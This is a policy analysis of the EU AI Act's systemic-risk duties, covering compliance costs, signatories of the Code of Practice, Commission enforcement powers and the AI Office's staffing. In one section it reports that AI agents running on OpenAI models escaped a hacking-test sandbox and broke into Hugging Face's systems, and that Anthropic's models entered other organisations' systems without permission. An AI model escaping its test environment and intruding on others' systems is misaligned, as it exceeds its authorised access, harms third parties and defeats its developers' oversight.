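*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites other estimates, that complying with the AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems and models and adds up to 17% to development costs. Neither figure separates out the cost of the systemic-risk duties. Seventeen percent of The Future Society's €234 million is about €40 million, roughly forty times the group's own compliance estimate for the same model, so it is worth checking what the percentage measures before quoting it.

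### The costs nobody has priced

The final code's rules on outside testing probably cost more than The Future Society allowed. The think tank assumed ten days of expert time for an ordinary evaluation. If a developer hires three evaluators for each of the four compulsory risks, for the 20 business days the code suggests, it needs 240 days of expert time. At the same daily rate, that costs $720,000, roughly five times what the think tank allowed for a model at the threshold. The rate may also be too low, because experts can charge more if they are scarce. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich (2025), in *The EU’s AI Act pushes transparency but could overwhelm developers with paperwork*, asks where enough qualified and truly independent experts would come from.

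The Future Society's cost estimate for internal evaluations covers only salaries, but testing also uses computing power. Testers may have to retrain a model to stop it refusing requests and then run it through long hacking tasks. If that took 2% as much computing as a €50 million training run, it would cost another €1 million.

The cost of security is harder to estimate because it depends on what a company already has. Google presumably had background checks, encryption and a team watching for intruders long before the code. A newer developer may have to build much of this from scratch and pay for it every year, so security could easily be its largest compliance cost.

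For the leading companies, delay could cost more than evaluators do. If a new model brings in an extra €500 million a year, releasing it a week late costs nearly €10 million in revenue, minus what customers spend when they buy a week later instead. A company can avoid the delay by running the tests during time it already needs before release.

Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of disclosing secrets. Brundage worried that if the AI Office stored forecasts of future capabilities insecurely, thieves would learn from them which companies to hack and what to look for. He thought the EU had not yet shown it could protect such material, though he was less sure of his advice on this point than of most of his other recommendations. The final code still requires companies to include forecasts in their frameworks.

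### Total cost and added cost

The total cost of a duty is everything a company spends to meet it. The added cost leaves out what the company would have spent anyway. If a developer would have spent €30 million on testing and security without the duty and now spends €32 million, its total cost is €32 million and its added cost is €2 million.

Both detailed estimates cover only added cost. The Future Society left out the red-teaming that companies already did, and Brundage assumed a company that was already taking reasonable steps against major risks. Added cost is the right measure of what the law costs a company, but it depends on what the company would have done without the law, which nobody can observe. Suppose that without the law, competition would have led the same developer to cut its spending to €20 million. The law's added cost is then €12 million, even though the budget has hardly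 changed. Such a cut is plausible, given how many companies have weakened their pledges to pause.

For a developer that has done little of the required work so far, the added cost of compliance is close to the total cost. The low estimates therefore apply to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and are of little use for judging the costs of a covered developer with no published framework.

### The same bill for a large and a small company

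Suppose, hypothetically, that the duties cost €10 million a year. A company with revenue of €10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and one with revenue of €300 million would spend 3.3%. The larger company would barely notice, but the smaller one might have to give up a good part of its research team, because €10 million would pay for 50 people at €200,000 each, or 100 to 150 at European salaries.

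That comparison assumes neither company already does any of the required work. If the larger company already does 90% of it and the smaller one 20%, their added costs are €1 million and €8 million, or 0.01% and 2.7% of revenue. As a share of revenue, the smaller company's added cost is then 267 times the larger company's, rather than 33 times.

A smaller company will usually pay less, because it has fewer models to assess. But much of the work doesn't depend on the company's size. In The Future Society's figures, investment in a model rises 33-fold between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, while the compliance cost less than doubles. And a company with revenue of €300 million is probably too big for the relief the code offers smaller firms.

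So a duty can be light for the largest American companies and still be heavy for a European provider in the upper tier. Mistral is such a provider only if its models belong in that tier. Heidrich goes further and says that startups and smaller companies may find the requirements impossible to meet. He gives no figures, and a cost of 3.3% of revenue would be painful but possible to pay. His description would better fit a young company that earns almost nothing and has spent most of its funding on one training run.

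For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed companies and civil-society groups that autumn and heard similar complaints. Two themes were a disproportionate burden on small and medium-sized firms and compliance as a competitive advantage. Large companies can gain from a costly rule if it costs their smaller rivals relatively more. The interviews covered the whole AI Act, though, so the complaints may mostly concern high-risk systems.

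### Who signed and who refused

Because there are no good cost figures, people have judged how burdensome companies find the code by whether they signed it. Of the thirteen plausible candidates for the upper tier, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the five Chinese developers haven't signed.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said this overreach would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. Kaplan didn't estimate the cost of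 these measures or say which ones he meant, so his statement doesn't show whether Meta objected mainly to the safety duties or to the copyright rules.

xAI was clearer. It said that it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter, but it called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). For xAI, the upper tier's duties were the acceptable part. That helps the defenders, although xAI's weak grades for risk assessment a year later suggest that it hadn't signed because it already did the work.

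Anthropic came closest to endorsing the defenders' argument. It said the code's frameworks "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and asked only that the rules stay flexible. Google was more reluctant. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said the final version was better than the early ones, but that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could still harm European competitiveness. The code doesn't require approval for a release, so "slower approvals" probably refers to the time that testing and paperwork take.

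The trade association CCIA Europe was more critical of the code than most of the large developers were. On the day the code came out, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) called the code's burden disproportionate. The association conceded that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, but it still found them too prescriptive, such as those on external evaluations, and thought the copyright section had become worse. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports a milder response from the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, which said companies would have to decide for themselves whether the code was workable.

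CCIA Europe also said that signatories would be worse off than companies that didn't sign. In May, it had joined Allied for Startups and others in warning that the draft could deter companies from taking part, in a statement published by EuroISPA (2025), a body for internet service providers. Most of the large American developers signed the final code within weeks, and Meta was the only one that signed no part of it.

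No large developer had left the code by September 2026, the month after enforcement began. The European Commission's list of signatories to the whole code had shrunk from 28 in April to 21. Eight little-known signatories, including Lawise and Cyber Institute, had left, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The list gives no reasons for the departures.

### What a signature shows

A company that cares only about cost will sign the code if using it adds less expense than proving compliance some other way. The cost of the Act's duties doesn't affect this choice, because they apply whether or not the company signs. It would make the same choice if the duties cost €1 million or €1 billion, provided it stayed in the European market.

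The Commission tried to make signing the code the easier choice. Its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised "streamlined compliance". Signatories also get a place on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. A company that dislikes parts of the code might sign partly to influence how officials interpret them.

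Business and politics also affect how companies respond. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* announced both the company's intention to sign the code and a commercial expansion in Europe, and said EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents, according to a text reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft therefore could not yet have worked out what compliance would cost. Smith also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

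Meta's refusal to sign the code is just as hard to interpret. If Kaplan was right that the code goes beyond the Act, signing would add duties that a company could otherwise avoid, and refusing might save money. But Meta may also have wanted to protest publicly against European regulation and been willing to accept closer supervision to do it.

The signatures rule out the most extreme view of the burden, because a company that expected the duties to cost more than its European business was worth would have left, and no large signatory has. The possible costs still span an enormous range, most of it well above The Future Society's figure of €1 million.

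Companies may also have had to change more than the claim of light duties suggests. Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described how the company had strengthened its approach to safety and security "in line with the EU framework". OpenAI has reason to exaggerate the changes when promoting its compliance, but if the description is accurate, its earlier practice wasn't enough to meet the framework.

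### Startups that build on the models

Supporters of strict duties argue that light rules for model developers shift work to the companies that use their models. Suppose 1,000 startups build products on one model and each spends €20,000 checking it for the same flaw. Together they spend €20 million looking for a flaw that the developer, with better access to the model, could probably have found for much less. The academics and organisations that wrote to Ursula von der Leyen in June 2025 were concerned about this kind of shift. The concern predates the code, as The Future Society reported in 2023 that startups and smaller firms were among those who objected to exempting general-purpose models from the Act.

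Hacker and colleagues found related complaints about unclear responsibilities, liability passing from one company to another, and dependence on large providers. They recommend clearer duties to cooperate for companies along the chain, and a voluntary repository of reference information about models.

The argument fits the lower tier better than the safety chapter. A startup selling a hiring tool needs to know whether the underlying model discriminates, but it wouldn't normally test whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. The safety chapter requires developers to test for the nerve-agent risk and usually lets them skip the discrimination test. Model reports also go to the AI Office, so the startup may never see the results. The startup still benefits from a model that is harder to misuse, but weakening the chapter would add little to its testing costs.

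Kaplan and Google make the opposite argument, that strict duties hurt startups by delaying models or keeping them out of Europe. The direct effect on prices should be tiny. If the company with revenue of €10 billion passed on its entire hypothetical €10 million compliance cost, a startup paying €100,000 a year for access would pay another €100. Delays could do much more harm, because a European startup that gets a better model three months after its American competitors may lose customers for good.

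There is little evidence that the safety duties have kept models out of the EU. Landauro (2026), in *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, reported in April that Anthropic was discussing its models with the Commission, including cybersecurity models that weren't yet available in the EU. Neither side said why they weren't available. Anthropic might have been worried about the rules, or it might have been limiting access to models with dangerous hacking abilities, which would be sensible even without a law.

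The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that under the code Anthropic had to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". The Act's duties normally depend on a model reaching the EU market, so it's unclear how far that obligation extends to a model that never does. But if the Commission keeps this reading, a signatory that withholds a model from Europe will lose European sales and still have to do at least some of the safety work.

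## What legal force adds to a promise

Supporters of the rules say the EU needs a law even if the leading companies already test their models, protect them from theft and publish safety frameworks. They argue that a company can withdraw a promise, that its rivals may never have made it, and that outsiders can't check whether anyone is keeping it.

Companies can withdraw their promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, but they cannot exempt themselves from Article 55. A signatory that left the code would still have to meet the Act's duties. It would no longer be bound by the code's explicit rule against going ahead when a risk is unacceptable, because Article 55 only requires companies to "assess and mitigate" risks. So the Act gives rather little direct support to the one promise that several companies have already weakened. Legislators can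 weaken a law too, as they did when they postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but they have to do it in public and for every company at once.

The argument about rivals is stronger, because Article 55 also binds companies that promised nothing. Cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will release products they haven't tested enough. A careful company loses less by testing for another two weeks if its competitors have to do the same. But the law has less control over open-weight models, because ordering a developer to withdraw a model doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

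The law should add most by making companies' promises easier to check. Wang and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute had to grade companies largely on what the companies chose to disclose, whereas the AI Office can demand documents they didn't publish. The public gains much less, because those documents go to the regulator. Everyone else has to trust the AI Office instead of the companies, which is an improvement only if the office asks good questions and acts on the answers.

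### From a question to a fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had a set of powers that *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as designed to escalate.

Article 91 lets the European Commission request documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose AI model. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

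If the answers aren't enough, or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model, including its source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case, it can make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the matter. This is the only point in the process where a company's voluntary promise can become legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

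Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the fixed sum matters only to smaller companies. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, it is 5% of turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request or refuses access to its model, as Mondaq reports, because Article 101 lists an ignored request alongside breaches of the duties themselves. Christoph incorrectly gives a lower maximum for these cases, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

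These sums are large next to any plausible cost of compliance. The hypothetical company with revenue of €10 billion and compliance costs of €10 million a year faces a maximum fine of €300 million, so complying would pay for itself if the company saw at least a one-in-thirty chance each year of being fined the maximum. A first fine would probably be much smaller, but losing the right to sell a flagship model in Europe could cost more than any fine.

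The Commission doesn't seem eager to go that far. Its paper *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with providers "a first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The AI Office had been holding such talks since 2025. But a company that gives evasive answers in these talks now risks a formal demand.

### Companies that haven't signed

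The same powers apply to companies that have not signed the code, which can expect closer questioning. Christoph thinks that if the AI Office visibly treats non-signatories differently, Meta in particular will have a reason to reconsider signing.

Outside testing is an example of how much could depend on the AI Office's attitude. Meta could cite Recital 114, as Microsoft did during drafting, to argue that tests by its own staff are enough. But in November 2026 Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). That goes further than the Act's wording and is roughly what the code requires, leaving out the code's exemptions. If the AI Office reads the law as she does, Meta will have gained little by refusing to sign the code, unless it is willing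 to fight the point in court.

Signatories face a similar uncertainty. The code isn't law, so the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act before it could fine a signatory that broke the code.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used Article 91 within a month, although accounts differ on the date. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which can't be right, because Virkkunen had already told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers that week, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* appeared on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn message she posted the following weekend, which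 is quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv, the Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
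- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen said some providers didn't receive these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The questions cover parts of the code on which companies have made little public, especially security and outside testing. The letters aren't public, but the reported subjects don't include how a company decides that a risk is acceptable, and much of the code depends on that decision.

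The other set of requests, the lower-tier one, covered training data and copyright. It went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal questions, so the informal approach had plainly failed with them, at least. Borak (2026) reports recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

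Companies had to reply to the Commission's letters, though this is less obvious than it should be. Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and a Commission spokesman used similar words, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Under the separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it replies and misleads the Commission, according to Mondaq. These letters concerned models, however, and Virkkunen had said in June that requests for information "will become mandatory" from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Companies are legally obliged to answer, according to Euractiv, but if one did not, the Commission would send another request before it could impose a fine.

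By 9 November, every company the AI Office had asked about safety had replied, and the office was still analysing the answers, Virkkunen said in DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. On 6 November, the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about a series of incidents that began in the summer.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents running on two of the models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ECO puts the number of agents at more than 700. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests.

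Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post". He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, as reported by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

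The officials can only have meant OpenAI's part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. With that qualification, the officials were better placed than Benifei to know what had reached the AI Office, but his broader complaint has held up well. In November Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

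OpenAI also filed a formal report of a serious incident. If the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, the report was due by 25 July. The filing date doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the report was on time.

### A failure to report, or a gap in the rules?

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that the law may not have required a report. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act doesn't cover these incidents, but that a Commission official told Euronews it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging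 Face incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

The Commission has a decent argument, because Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that come from developing a model, and it would be odd to make a company assess those risks but not report the harm they cause. The Commission also counts all versions from one pre-training run as the same model. If a company's escaped agent runs on a new version of a model already sold in Europe, the company will struggle to argue that the model isn't on the market. A completely new, unreleased model is much harder to bring under the Act. This gap is unfortunate because the newest models are also the ones people understand least.

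Another case looks more like a failure to report. On 18 September 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had submitted no official report on a separate security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company. But Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Either OpenAI broke the rule, or the rule doesn't require a formal report of a security incident that worried the regulator. The Commission could settle this by clarifying the threshold.

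Neither question arises for some incidents because the company hasn't noticed them. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their own agents are doing. A reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so a developer with poor monitoring can overlook an incident and still comply with the deadline. But the code requires companies to look for incidents, so the August question about monitoring may matter more than the deadlines.

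The AI Office's questions of 6 November suggest that individual reports weren't giving it a full picture. DN reports that the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices. Complete reports would already have answered most of these questions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes the related criticism that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene in what they do. Agents can do serious damage over a weekend, so a model report updated every six months won't help much.

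Even so, the Act gave the Commission a power to require answers that the earlier promises didn't. Without it, OpenAI and Anthropic could have published their own accounts and declined to answer further questions. But the Hugging Face case doesn't show how much the law changes what companies disclose, because the victim had already noticed the attack and gone public. A better test would be an incident that only the developer knew about.

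### OpenAI's account of its own compliance

On 31 July, the day Commission officials were answering questions about the hacks, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code. 高 describes an OpenAI blog post that names testing before release, system cards (public reports on a model's abilities and tests), a network of red-teamers and the Model Spec, a published description of how OpenAI's models should behave.

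This partly supports the light-burden claim, since OpenAI had red-teamed its models and published system cards well before the code existed, and the White House promises already included both. But a list of practices doesn't show how well they work. The code's security objectives include sandboxes that isolate a model from other systems, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from one that same month. Someone reading only the company's account could not have told a good sandbox from a bad one, but the AI Office can ask for the test results or, under Article 92, examine the model.

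### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Shortly before the powers took effect, the non-profit SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few developers of the most capable models. Cyber risks were one possible starting point, but she warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

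A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. That is about three safety staff for each of the thirteen companies most likely to be covered, and the code's drafters had wanted 100. The Commission had proposed adding 38 enforcement staff, but those posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

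The present team is large enough to read the companies' reports and question them closely, but evaluating models would be harder. If each evaluation took 240 days of expert time, as in the earlier example of outside testing, it would take one person slightly more than a working year. Evaluating one model a year from each of the thirteen companies would occupy about 14 people, more than a third of the safety team, not counting the work of following up incidents. The office could evaluate three or four models a year without much trouble. Touzet's advice to concentrate on a few developers is therefore sensible, and probably unavoidable.

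The AI Office's expertise may matter more than its headcount. It needs people who can tell whether a biological evaluation was too easy, and Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. The Commission gets some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model. But the Digital Omnibus adds to the office's work by making it responsible for more AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model.

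Outside information could help a small team do more. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on a model to report suspected rule-breaking by its provider. A tip from an engineer who knows which test her employer skipped could save the team weeks of reading.

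Political pressure could also make the Commission prefer talks even where a fine is justified. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the companies likely to be subject to the upper-tier duties are American, so any large fine under Article 101 risks the same response.

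By early December 2026, four months into enforcement, the Commission had announced no formal investigation, model evaluation or fine over the systemic-risk duties. Euronews had described the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic in October, but in November Virkkunen still called investigations a possibility. The next visible step under the Act, on 2 December, was a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which is unrelated to the systemic-risk duties.

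It is too early to call this weakness. Christoph notes that the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, produced no fines in their first year either, though the Commission opened formal proceedings within months. The AI Office's delay is more worrying. It sent its detailed questions about the summer's incidents almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and by then the companies had had plenty of time to build their next models.
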